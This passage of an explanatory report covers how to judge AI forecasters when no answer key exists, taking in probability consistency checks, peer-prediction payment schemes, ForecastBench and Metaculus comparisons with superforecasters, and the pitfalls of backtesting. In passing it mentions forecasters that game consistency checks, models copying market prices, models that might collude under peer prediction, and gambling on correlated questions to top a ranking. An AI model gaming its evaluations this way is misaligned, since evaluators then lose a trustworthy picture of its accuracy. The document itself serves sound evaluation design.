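A bettor could profit from either contradiction if the forecaster bought and sold tickets priced at the stated probabilities, each paying $1 if its forecast comes true. In the first case, the bettor sells the forecaster a ticket on the event for 60 cents and a ticket against it for 55 cents. Exactly one of them pays out, so the bettor takes in $1.15, pays $1 and keeps 15 cents. In the second case, the bettor sells a ticket on the event happening by 2030 for 30 cents and buys one on it happening by 2035 for 25 cents. If the event happens by 2030, the two payouts cancel, and if it hasn't happened by 2035, neither ticket pays, so the bettor keeps the 5-cent difference. If it happens between the two dates, the bettor gains another dollar.

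The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that this test is complete, meaning that a set of probabilities is compatible with the laws of probability exactly when no combination of bets guarantees a loss. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the theorem to evaluate AI systems without an answer key. The size of a contradiction is the largest guaranteed profit per ticket traded, which is 7.5 cents for the 60% and 55% forecasts and 2.5 cents for the two dates. The same arithmetic gives a minimum error, since 60% and 55% add up to 115% and at least one of them must therefore be too high by at least 7.5 points.

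These are the main checks, with invented forecasts that fail them:

| Check | Rule | Forecasts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | A 60%, not A 55% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same probability | 70% and 40% |
| Time order | P(by 2030) ≤ P(by 2035) | 30% and 25% |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | A 30%, B 20%, both 25% |
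| Conditioning | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | A 40%, B given A 50%, both 30% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chance of each | 30% if B, 10% if not B, but A 35% |

Language models give slightly different probabilities from one run to the next, so a useful measure has to tolerate small violations. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a market in which prices move as the bettor trades, which limits the profit. If the forecaster gives $p$ to an event and $r$ to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

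$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-r)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,r}\right).$$

If a forecaster gives an event 60% and its negation 55%, the guaranteed profit is 0.023. A profit of 0.01 or more counts as a failure, and 50% and 60% give roughly that value. The measure is stricter near 0 and 100%. Probabilities of 1% and 89% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but the guaranteed profit is 0.057. This strictness suits the office's 40 questions, where the difference between 1% and 11% could change a decision.

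### Results for chess programs and language models

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents a way to find mistakes in models whose answers people cannot verify. Chess programs are the clearest case, because no person can say whether a program that plays far better than any human has judged a position correctly. But rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who should win. Fluri and colleagues tested 200,000 such positions on Leela Chess Zero, which rates each one from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.1 in 6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in about one case in a thousand. A search designed to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, so a few random checks can easily miss a rare but serious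 fault.

They also put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 11% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-3.5. Paraphrasing a question moved GPT-4's answer by more than 20 points in 13% of cases, and randomness between runs explained less than a fifth of such inconsistencies. Some of its forecasts also implied that sporting records would get worse over time. GPT-4 did worst on conditional probabilities, failing 59% of the checks, although a smaller gap counted as a failure there.

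None of this shows that a more consistent forecaster is more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested that on questions that had since resolved, 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 written from news articles. They built 500 groups of linked questions for each of ten checks, and gave them to forecasters based on eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. (The most expensive model, o1-preview, got only 50 groups per check.) They then compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score. In this table, a positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations also had worse Brier scores:

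| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions | Checks o1-mini failed, sites | Checks o1-mini failed, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | 23% |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 | | |

The conditioning check was the best guide, perhaps because a forecaster can pass it only by tracking how events affect one another. The negation check was useless on the news questions. With a second measure of inconsistency, based on how far the forecasts differ from what random sampling would produce, the correlations for all ten checks rose to 0.85 and 0.66.

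Part of the relation exists because better models are better at most things. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and colleagues used few forecasters and left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25. More importantly for the office, they compared different forecasters on the same questions, while the office wants to know how its one forecaster's accuracy differs between old questions and new ones. The office could compare the rate of violations on the two sets. A much higher rate on the 40 would be a reason for concern, but these correlations don't show how many points of accuracy to deduct.

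Newer models are still inconsistent when they answer linked questions separately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with a search tool on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a test that draws on prediction markets and public data. The probabilities for an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but their sum was typically off by about 22 points. Where exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, the sum was typically off by about 47 points. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most of the models it tested, but it compared the probabilities that a model gave to different outcomes of a single event. Staying consistent within one event is presumably easier than across separate questions. Training can also help. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which a model became more consistent even though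 it was trained only to predict outcomes.

### From consistency to accuracy

Replacing contradictory forecasts with the nearest consistent ones always reduces their total squared error, but it can make an individual forecast worse. If the office changes its forecasts of 60% that the event will happen and 55% that it won't to the nearest pair that adds up to 100%, which is 52.5% and 47.5%, the total squared error falls by 0.011 whether or not the event happens. But the office cares about the first forecast, and if the event happens, 52.5% is worse than 60%, and all of the improvement came from the second forecast.

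Yuan and colleagues give an example with two questions about one election. A forecaster puts the chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and the chance of winning by at least 5% at 50%. The nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, the correction improves both forecasts, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast, which was exactly right, less accurate.

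In their experiments, this kind of correction removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model untrained for the task to reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation, but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model trained to read the forecaster's reasoning on all the linked questions was the most accurate. It cut violations by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without access to the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. So a contradiction seems most useful as a prompt to look at the arguments behind both answers. Averaging ten separate forecasts of the same event, with no consistency checks, improved the Brier score by 6.6%.

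Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, could measure the relation between consistency and error more directly because they used 1,000 small artificial worlds with known probabilities. Kev, the system with the lowest overall error, was very inconsistent. Its probabilities for an event and its negation added up to a total that differed from 100% by 51 percentage points on average, compared with 9 points for Jev, a less accurate system.

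They also compared two ways of asking for the same probability. In one case Jev answered 84% to a direct question and 97% when choosing between two options, but the true probability was 69%. Two answers 13 points apart must be wrong by at least 6.5 points on average, but these were wrong by 21 on average because both were too high. Across the systems they tested, disagreement accounted for only 11–52% of the average error. Both answers shared the rest of the error, so comparing them can't reveal it.

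A forecaster can also pass many checks without knowing anything. One that always answers 50% passes every check in the table above except conditioning. A developer could make any forecaster pass the negation check by having it answer each question once and subtract that answer from 100% for the negation. Paleka and colleagues built a more general version, which asks GPT-4o mini several linked questions and adjusts its answers to remove the bettor's profit. The adjusted forecaster did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Fluri and colleagues had a similar result when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both. Large negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

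The office should therefore hide some of its checks from whoever builds or tunes the forecaster, and write new ones from time to time. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary search for checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. They have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so that anyone can compare forecasters now and score them later.

The most informative check on the 40 questions may be to ask the forecaster for the chance that at least one of the events happens. If it gives each event 1%, that chance must lie between 1% and 40%. (It would be 33% if the events were independent.) A forecaster that answers 60% has contradicted itself, and the office should find out which answer has the better argument behind it. An answer of 20% would be consistent with the other forecasts, but no number of passed checks like this would show that the forecasts are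 right. If each event really had a 30% chance, the forecasts would all be far too low, yet no bettor could use them to guarantee a profit. As Andrews puts it, a system can be perfectly coherent and have beliefs that are "terrible".

### Paying people for honest answers

With several forecasters, the office can also compare each one's answers with the others'. Economists developed most methods for doing this to get honest answers when nobody can check the truth, or can check it only too late. For example, experts have little reason to care about a bonus that depends on whether a global catastrophe happens. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 such methods and judges the evidence still too sparse and weak to recommend using them.

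The simplest method is to pay people for agreeing with one another, but this rewards them for guessing the popular answer. Lehmann gives the example of a person labelling a photograph who recognises an Iberian lynx but expects everyone else to write "lynx". That person can expect to earn more by writing "lynx" too.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, tries to remove this incentive by asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The rest depends on whether the person's own answer is more common than the group predicted:

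$$\text{information score} = \ln\frac{\text{share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}.$$

*A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that 50% of people choose when the average prediction was that 25% would. The answer scores $\ln 2 = 0.69$, but it would have scored −0.41 if the average prediction had been 75%.

People can expect honest answers to score well because they reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who expects a treaty to collapse has probably seen signs of trouble that others have seen too. That person therefore expects the opinion to be more common than people on the other side predict, and so to score well. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists the assumptions behind Prelec's proof: everyone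 starts from the same prior beliefs, people's evidence is independent once the truth is given, and the group is large. Even then, honesty is the best strategy only if the others are honest. The advantage of honesty also shrinks when everyone already knows how popular each answer is, or when people give the same answer for different reasons, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes in applying the method to language models.

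Most experiments have tested the effect of telling people that honest answers would earn the most, rather than the effect of the scoring itself. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works. Weaver and Prelec, for example, asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. People who were told that honesty would earn the most claimed fewer invented names, even when they earned money for every name they claimed. In one experiment, people only saw their scores, without being told this, and they still claimed fewer invented names as the survey went on. That is some evidence for the scoring itself, but recognising a name is much easier than forecasting. When researchers used the method for American football forecasts, even people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts.

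Groups can also learn to exploit such rules. Gao and colleagues had people play repeated rounds of peer prediction, a related method that pays each person according to how well their report predicts another's. The players soon settled on dishonest reports that paid more than honest ones. People on a fixed fee were more honest, though honesty took no effort in this game, which favoured the fixed fee. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, but its theorems cover a model that deceives alone, not models that collude.

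### Scoring against a peer's answer or a skilled group

Surrogate scoring rules aim to estimate the score that a forecaster would get if the outcome were known. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, put another forecaster's answer in place of the outcome and then correct for that peer's mistakes. Suppose the peer is wrong with probability $e$, whichever way the question resolves. If the peer says "yes", the surrogate Brier score is

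$$\frac{(1-e)\,B_{\text{yes}} - e\,B_{\text{no}}}{1-2e},$$

where $B_{\text{yes}}$ and $B_{\text{no}}$ are the forecaster's Brier scores for each possible outcome. If the peer says "no", $B_{\text{yes}}$ and $B_{\text{no}}$ change places.

For a forecast of 90% and a peer who is wrong 20% of the time, the surrogate score is −0.26 when the peer says "yes" and 1.08 when the peer says "no". If the event happens, the peer says "yes" 80% of the time, so the average score is 0.01. If it doesn't happen, the average is 0.81. Both averages equal the true Brier scores. A single surrogate score can be far from the true score, so the method needs many questions.

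Liu and Chen estimate peers' error rates from how often two peers, and how often three, answer "yes" to the same question. The method requires that peers' errors be independent given the true answer, and that each peer's error rates be the same on every question. It also requires knowing whether "yes" or "no" is the more common outcome. Suppose 70% of questions resolve "yes" and the peers are right 80% of the time. Their answers would show the same pattern if only 30% resolved "yes" and they were wrong 80% of the time. When these conditions hold and there are enough questions and people, forecasters do best by answering honestly whatever strategy the others use, provided the others' answers carry some information.

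On seven collections of human judgements, the surrogate scores ranked people much as true scores did, and on data from a forecasting competition they came close to participants' real average Brier scores. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used peer-based scores to weight each person's forecasts. Across 14 collections of human forecasts, the weighted averages were more accurate than those from existing methods. So these scores can help find the better forecasters in a group when their errors are reasonably independent. AI forecasters make many of the same mistakes, so the office's estimates of their error rates would be too low. If they all gave 1% to each of the 40 events, the method would correctly detect that their answers don't distinguish one question from another, and score them all zero.

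In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, the organisers divide forecasters into groups and pay each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's median. This rewards honest forecasts if people expect the other group's median to be a better guide to the truth than any one person's opinion, because working out the truth then helps them predict that median.

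In an experiment with 1,284 people and ten forecasting tasks, Karger and colleagues paid some a flat fee, scored some against real outcomes, and paid others for predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments. Those who predicted superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those on a flat fee. They were slightly but not significantly less accurate than people scored on outcomes, and they spent as much time and consulted as many sources. Lehmann points out that the experiment tested something easier than the proposed method, because ordinary participants had good reason to think superforecasters knew better. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Their medians were fairly similar, but nobody could check whether the estimates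 were right.

According to Lehmann, Atanasov and colleagues found that scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy on low-probability events about as much as the ordinary Brier score did.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which asked superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Its organisers cite evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this holds over decades. In the tournament, people who predicted others' forecasts well also gave lower risks. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median among the fifth of superforecasters who predicted others best was 0.088%. The top fifth of experts on the same measure often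 gave risks about ten times lower than the experts as a whole.

This could mean that careful forecasters reject high estimates. One participant recalled people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Checking that each person's probabilities never fall as the deadline moves later would have identified them immediately. But people whose own views are close to the group's may also find it easier to predict the group's views, which would make them look skilled whether or not the group is right.

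The main weakness of peer scoring for an event without precedent is that it can penalise a forecaster who has good reason to disagree with the others. Suppose a forecaster has found a good reason to put one of the 40 events at 30%, but expects the other group's median to be 1%. If the payment depends on the squared gap between the forecast and that median, the forecaster can expect a penalty of 0.084 for reporting 30% and none for reporting 1%, and so earns more by hiding the disagreement. If the event then happens, the forecasters who reported about 1% will have had the best peer scores. The office should therefore ask for the reasons behind an outlying forecast before using peer scores to discount it.

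## Testing AI forecasters on kinds of question they have not met

The office knows the outcomes of its 400 old questions, so it can use them to simulate meeting a new kind of question. It sets aside every question of one kind, estimates the forecaster's accuracy from the rest, and compares that estimate with the forecaster's actual accuracy on the questions it set aside. Repeating this for each kind directly measures how much accuracy tends to change when the subject changes.

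### Leaving out a whole kind

Testers usually set questions aside at random, but that makes the test too easy. If the record contains six questions about one election, a random split will probably put some in the tuning set and the rest in the test set. The test then measures accuracy on questions closely related to those used for tuning. Testers can avoid this by leaving every election question out of the tuning set.

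The office can't remove elections from a language model's training data. It can only keep them out of the steps it controls, such as choosing between forecasters, writing their instructions and recalibrating their answers. Dai and colleagues ran a test of this sort. They fitted two standard corrections on two forecasting sites and tried them on a third, where both made calibration worse.

Two kinds of question would give the office only two results, so it should divide its record more finely. Suppose it has eight kinds, with 50 questions each:

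| Kind left out | Accuracy on it | Accuracy on the other seven | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court rulings | 90% | 78.6% | +11.4 |
| Legislation | 88% | 78.9% | +9.1 |
| Elections | 86% | 79.1% | +6.9 |
| Central banks | 84% | 79.4% | +4.6 |
| Diplomacy | 80% | 80.0% | 0 |
| Company results | 76% | 80.6% | −4.6 |
| Disease counts | 72% | 81.1% | −9.1 |
| Share prices | 64% | 82.3% | −18.3 |

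The changes average zero because the office has only compared each kind with the others. If it also tuned or recalibrated on the other seven kinds each time, the average change would probably be a fall, because some of the benefit of tuning would not carry over to the eighth.

The spread is more useful. The eight accuracies have a standard deviation of 8.9 points. With 50 questions per kind, chance alone would produce about 5.7, which leaves about 7 points for real differences between kinds. For 40 questions of a ninth kind, the office also has to allow for chance in those 40 answers (6.3 points) and for its uncertainty about the average (3.1 points):

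$$\sqrt{7^2 + 6.3^2 + 3.1^2} \approx 10 \text{ points}.$$

Eight kinds of question are too few to estimate the spread precisely, so a 95% range extends about 2.4 times this distance on either side of 80%. Its lower end is about 23 right answers out of 40, compared with a lower end of 27 for a random draw.

A cruder calculation needs fewer assumptions. If the ninth kind is a random draw from the same pool as the other eight, and each batch is the same size, each of the nine is equally likely to be the worst. The chance that accuracy on the ninth will be lower than on share prices, the worst of the eight, is therefore one in nine. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 tested kinds, however many questions each contained. The office can apply the same calculation to calibration by recording, for each kind, how far average confidence exceeds accuracy.

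Both calculations assume that the new kind resembles a random draw from the old ones, and the 40 questions almost certainly don't. The old kinds are in the record because people thought of asking about them and got answers fairly soon, while the office is asking about the 40 because the event has never occurred. The office can reduce this mismatch by choosing more carefully what to leave out, for example every question about something that had no precedent at the time, such as a country's first default or a court's first ruling on a new law. The record may contain only a dozen of these, but they are probably a better guide to the 40 than 50 questions about share prices.

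### Where AI forecasters stand on ordinary questions

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is the main public comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 yes/no questions of two types. A program writes the 250 "dataset" questions, such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average, by filling templates with public data. The 250 "market" questions come from forecasting and betting sites, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. Both types count equally towards the overall score.

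*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced the test and reported that AI models did significantly worse than the median superforecaster. A year later, the best model had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extended the trend in *How well can large language models predict the future?* and projected that the best model would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

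*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for the leading system (from the company Cassi AI), 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that a gap at least this large would appear 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, which is compatible with parity but doesn't prove it. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no earlier AI system had done.

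The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the institute compares them with later AI systems by adjusting every score for the difficulty of the questions. It acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises the comparison on these grounds. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but its main point is sound. The people in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The AI systems have therefore matched the median of individuals working in unusual conditions, and may not have matched a team. Good Judgment also disputes the institute's view that market questions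 demand judgement about novel events. Two of the institute's examples, whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, look much like dataset questions.

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions each season. These are the average scores per question of a team of the ten best bots against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

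| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so it is no evidence that the professionals were better. Metaculus gives the spring result, on 297 questions, a 95% range from −4.87 to 2.37, so a modest lead for either side would also fit the data. But Wilson also reports that in the summer four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. These results should concern anyone with an ordinary AI forecaster, and the office can't assume that its own is among the ten best bots.

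AI systems have also started to win open competitions, taking first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from the newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, cautions that such placings are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests.

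### How much of the score comes from the market price

ForecastBench gives most competitors the current market price along with each market question, and some models have copied it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Copying the price earns a good score because prediction markets are accurate, but it shows little skill.

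*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much the entrants added to the market price. Of 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price on the day their forecasts were due. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for running 527 tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. People had singled out both before the analysis, so it is reasonable to test them on their own. Both then beat the price (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017, respectively), though the superforecasters' result comes from only 57 questions.

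This comparison is slightly harsh on the entrants, because the price they saw was ten days old. The old price had a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.077 for the price on the due date. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard would have scored at least as well by submitting the old price unchanged.

ForecastBench also tests its own basic models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus reports the results on an index where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Without the price, the typical score was 51.5, hardly better than always answering 50%. With the price, it was 68.1, below the 70.9 that copying the price would have scored.

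This probably matters more to the office than the question of parity. An event that has never occurred may have no active market, leaving forecasters without a price to start from. The basic models had no search tools, and a system like Cassi's would presumably do better than they did without a price, but there is no paired test of the outside entrants. The office can check its own record for the same dependence by comparing accuracy on questions with and without a public market price.

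Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that suggests the same thing. An AI system matched the market in forecasting the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, but according to its explanations, it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions.

### Differences between topics

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, put 150 questions from prediction markets, 25 on each of six topics, to four models without search tools. All the questions came from after the models' training data ended. These are the shares they got right:

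| Topic | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84% | 84% | 84% | 88% |
| Technology | 68% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Politics | 64% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Entertainment | 52% | 68% | 68% | 64% |
| Finance | 56% | 44% | 48% | 40% |
| Sports | 52% | 48% | 48% | 60% |

An evaluator who estimated GPT-5's accuracy on sports from its accuracy on the other five topics would have expected 65%, but the result was 52%. Using the same method for geopolitics, the evaluator would have expected 58%, but the result was 84%. Some of this error is chance. Accuracy on each topic has a standard error of nearly 10 points, and differences between topics as large as GPT-5's would arise about 15% of the time even if its accuracy were the same on every topic. For GPT-4.1, that probability is between 1% and 2%. All four models did best on geopolitics, but they answered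 the same 25 questions, which may have been easy.

The study's accuracy figures are safer to use than its Brier scores. GPT-4.1 has a Brier score of 0.40 on geopolitics, although it was right 88% of the time. If it gave each chosen answer a probability of at least 50%, its score could be no worse than 0.34, because a right answer would score at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1. Some of the models' confidence in "no" was apparently scored as a probability of "yes", as in Nel's study.

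Karkar and Chopra then gave the models up to ten news excerpts per question. All four became more accurate on finance, but three became less accurate on entertainment, and only GPT-5 improved over all 150 questions. One model had correctly predicted that applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. After it was given the news, it interpreted MATS as the Mid-America Trucking Show and changed its answer. Forecasts of unprecedented events may be especially prone to this error, because most of the articles a search finds will be about something else.

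Reliable comparisons between topics need many more questions, about 246 per kind to measure accuracy to within 5 points, or nearly 2,000 for eight kinds. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) show in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that AI agents can now produce sets of this size. Their system read news articles and company forecasts, wrote 1,499 questions within a week, and settled them a few months later. After checking 100 by hand, they estimate that about 4% of the questions were flawed and about 5% of the recorded answers were wrong. An office could use such a system to write questions of a kind its forecaster has never faced.

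The system's questions were still unevenly spread across topics, with 337 on regulation and 29 on elections, and all of them were due to resolve within about three months. Bosse and colleagues also explain that generating questions from regular data, such as weather or share prices, doesn't help much because these questions tend to be trivial or to resolve together.

### Conditional questions and a world that can be replayed

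A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a recession if parliament rejects the budget. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. According to Alexander, the systems didn't seem to fully understand what a conditional was. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is working on a better measurement.

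Conditional questions are slow to test because they can be scored only if the condition comes true. If that happens a quarter of the time, an evaluator has to ask 160 questions to score 40. A correct answer may also not help with a decision, since a recession that follows a rejected budget may have other causes. Alexander suggests that an AI system could approach the causal question by making a separate forecast for every combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes/no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which a machine could work through but no person would. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

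The institute plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, in which players build and defend empires. A tester can save a game, let it run to the end many times, and count how often each outcome occurs. A real-world forecast of 70% can be compared with only one outcome, but 1,000 replays let the tester estimate a probability near 70% with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

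The tester can also load the saved game, change one thing, and run it again. Suppose a city builds walls in 400 of 1,000 unaltered replays, and enemies attack it in 240 of those (60%) but in only 120 of the other 600 (20%). The correct conditional forecasts are 60% with walls and 20% without. But the city may build walls because it sees an army coming. If the tester forces the city to build walls in every replay, the attack rate might be 30%, and if the tester forbids walls, it might be 40%. Walls then reduce the risk of attack by 10 points, even though attacks are 40 points more common in the unaltered replays with walls. A forecaster that also answers 60% and 20% when walls are forced or forbidden has confused the conditional forecasts with the effect of building walls.

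Results from a game may not carry over to the real world. Alexander argues that the real world is harder to forecast, but that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting isn't obviously different in the two settings, so the game can at least supply preliminary data. But Freeciv has fixed rules, the saved file contains everything that affects the outcome apart from chance, and players can't invent weapons that the programmers left out. A forecaster that confuses conditional and causal questions in the game will probably do so elsewhere, but one that keeps them apart in the game may still fail when its information omits important causes.

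The game could also closely resemble the office's own problem. A tester could show the forecaster 50 complete games in which some event never happened, ask how likely the event is in the next game, and then measure the true probability by replaying the game thousands of times.

### How tests on past questions mislead

Waiting for new questions to resolve takes months, so most tests use backtesting, which means asking the forecaster about past events as if they had not happened yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways backtesting can overstate a forecaster's ability.

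The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An evaluator in 2025 could use that question only because she had died, since otherwise it would have stayed open until 2026. A forecaster can therefore deduce the answer from the question's presence in a 2025 test, without any information about the Queen. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one collection and at least 10% in another. Evaluators can avoid it by using only questions that would have been settled by the test date whatever the answer.

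Questions written from news reports after the event have a similar problem, because newspapers report what happened more often than what didn't. One collection asked whether police would find a body in a bin on a particular block of a street in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even simple programs got over 80% of the questions in that collection right by picking up such hints.

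Search engines can leak answers too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the top results were about US politics, although the date did not become politically important until 2021. One page had the wrong date. Another did predate 2020, but the search engine had probably ranked it highly because of what happened later. Filtering out pages that mention later events would fix only the first problem. A safer method is to search pages saved before the cutoff date, using a search program that was not trained on later data.

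The model may also have memorised the outcome during training. Evaluators often check for this by comparing its scores on questions from before and after its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved after their training ended, so none could have memorised an answer, and split the questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half, which the check would treat as a sign of memorisation. This happened because the models' training data was more informative about the period just after it ended than about later months.

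It can be proved that, without outside information, no number of backtest questions can separate a model's memory of the answers from its legitimate knowledge. If a model has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions from before its training ended, its score without memorised answers could be anything from 0.10 to 1.

Even a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a forecaster's score. Suppose a forecaster would have given 40% to an event that then happened, for a penalty of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the penalty falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. According to Zhang and Stadie, the distortion is greatest for outcomes that surprised the crowd and were well covered in the training data. These famous surprises are also the past events that most resemble the office's 40 questions, so a good backtest score on them deserves particular suspicion.

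One remedy is to compare the forecaster with a second model whose training data cannot include any of the outcomes. Suppose the forecaster's Brier score rises from 0.10 on questions from before its training ended to 0.17 on later ones, while the second model's rises from 0.15 to 0.18 on the same two sets. The second model's rise of 0.03 reflects harder questions and fading knowledge, so the other 0.04 of the forecaster's 0.07 rise is attributed to memorised answers. This works only if knowledge fades at the same rate in both models. A second model too weak to benefit from recent knowledge will make the leak look larger than it is. The other remedy is to look for a sudden jump in errors when training ended, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. When Zhang and Stadie applied these methods to leading models, they found one clear sign of a leak, and no significant leak in five models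 whose scores had looked suspicious. The office can avoid most of this problem by testing only on questions that resolved after the model's release.

Correlated questions can also let a forecaster top the ranking by gambling. Suppose 100 questions each have a 90% chance of "yes" if one candidate wins an election and 10% if the other does, and the election is a coin toss. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whoever wins. One who assumes the first candidate will win, and answers 90% to everything, scores 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 otherwise. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse than 0.25, but if several forecasters gamble and each candidate is backed by at least one of them, a gambler comes first whichever candidate wins. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods with different starting dates, so that no single event decides the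 result.

One kind of question can dominate a test's overall score. Of the 6,402 questions in an early version of ForecastBench, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. The Brier score, where lower is better, can also give too little weight to skill at predicting rare events. Suppose a test has 50 questions with a 50% chance of "yes" and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who gets every rare-event question exactly right but answers 50% on all the others scores 0.125. One who answers 5% on every rare-event question but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others does better, scoring about 0.10. An office that cares about rare events should therefore score them separately, or it may choose the wrong forecaster.

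### Judgements nobody can check

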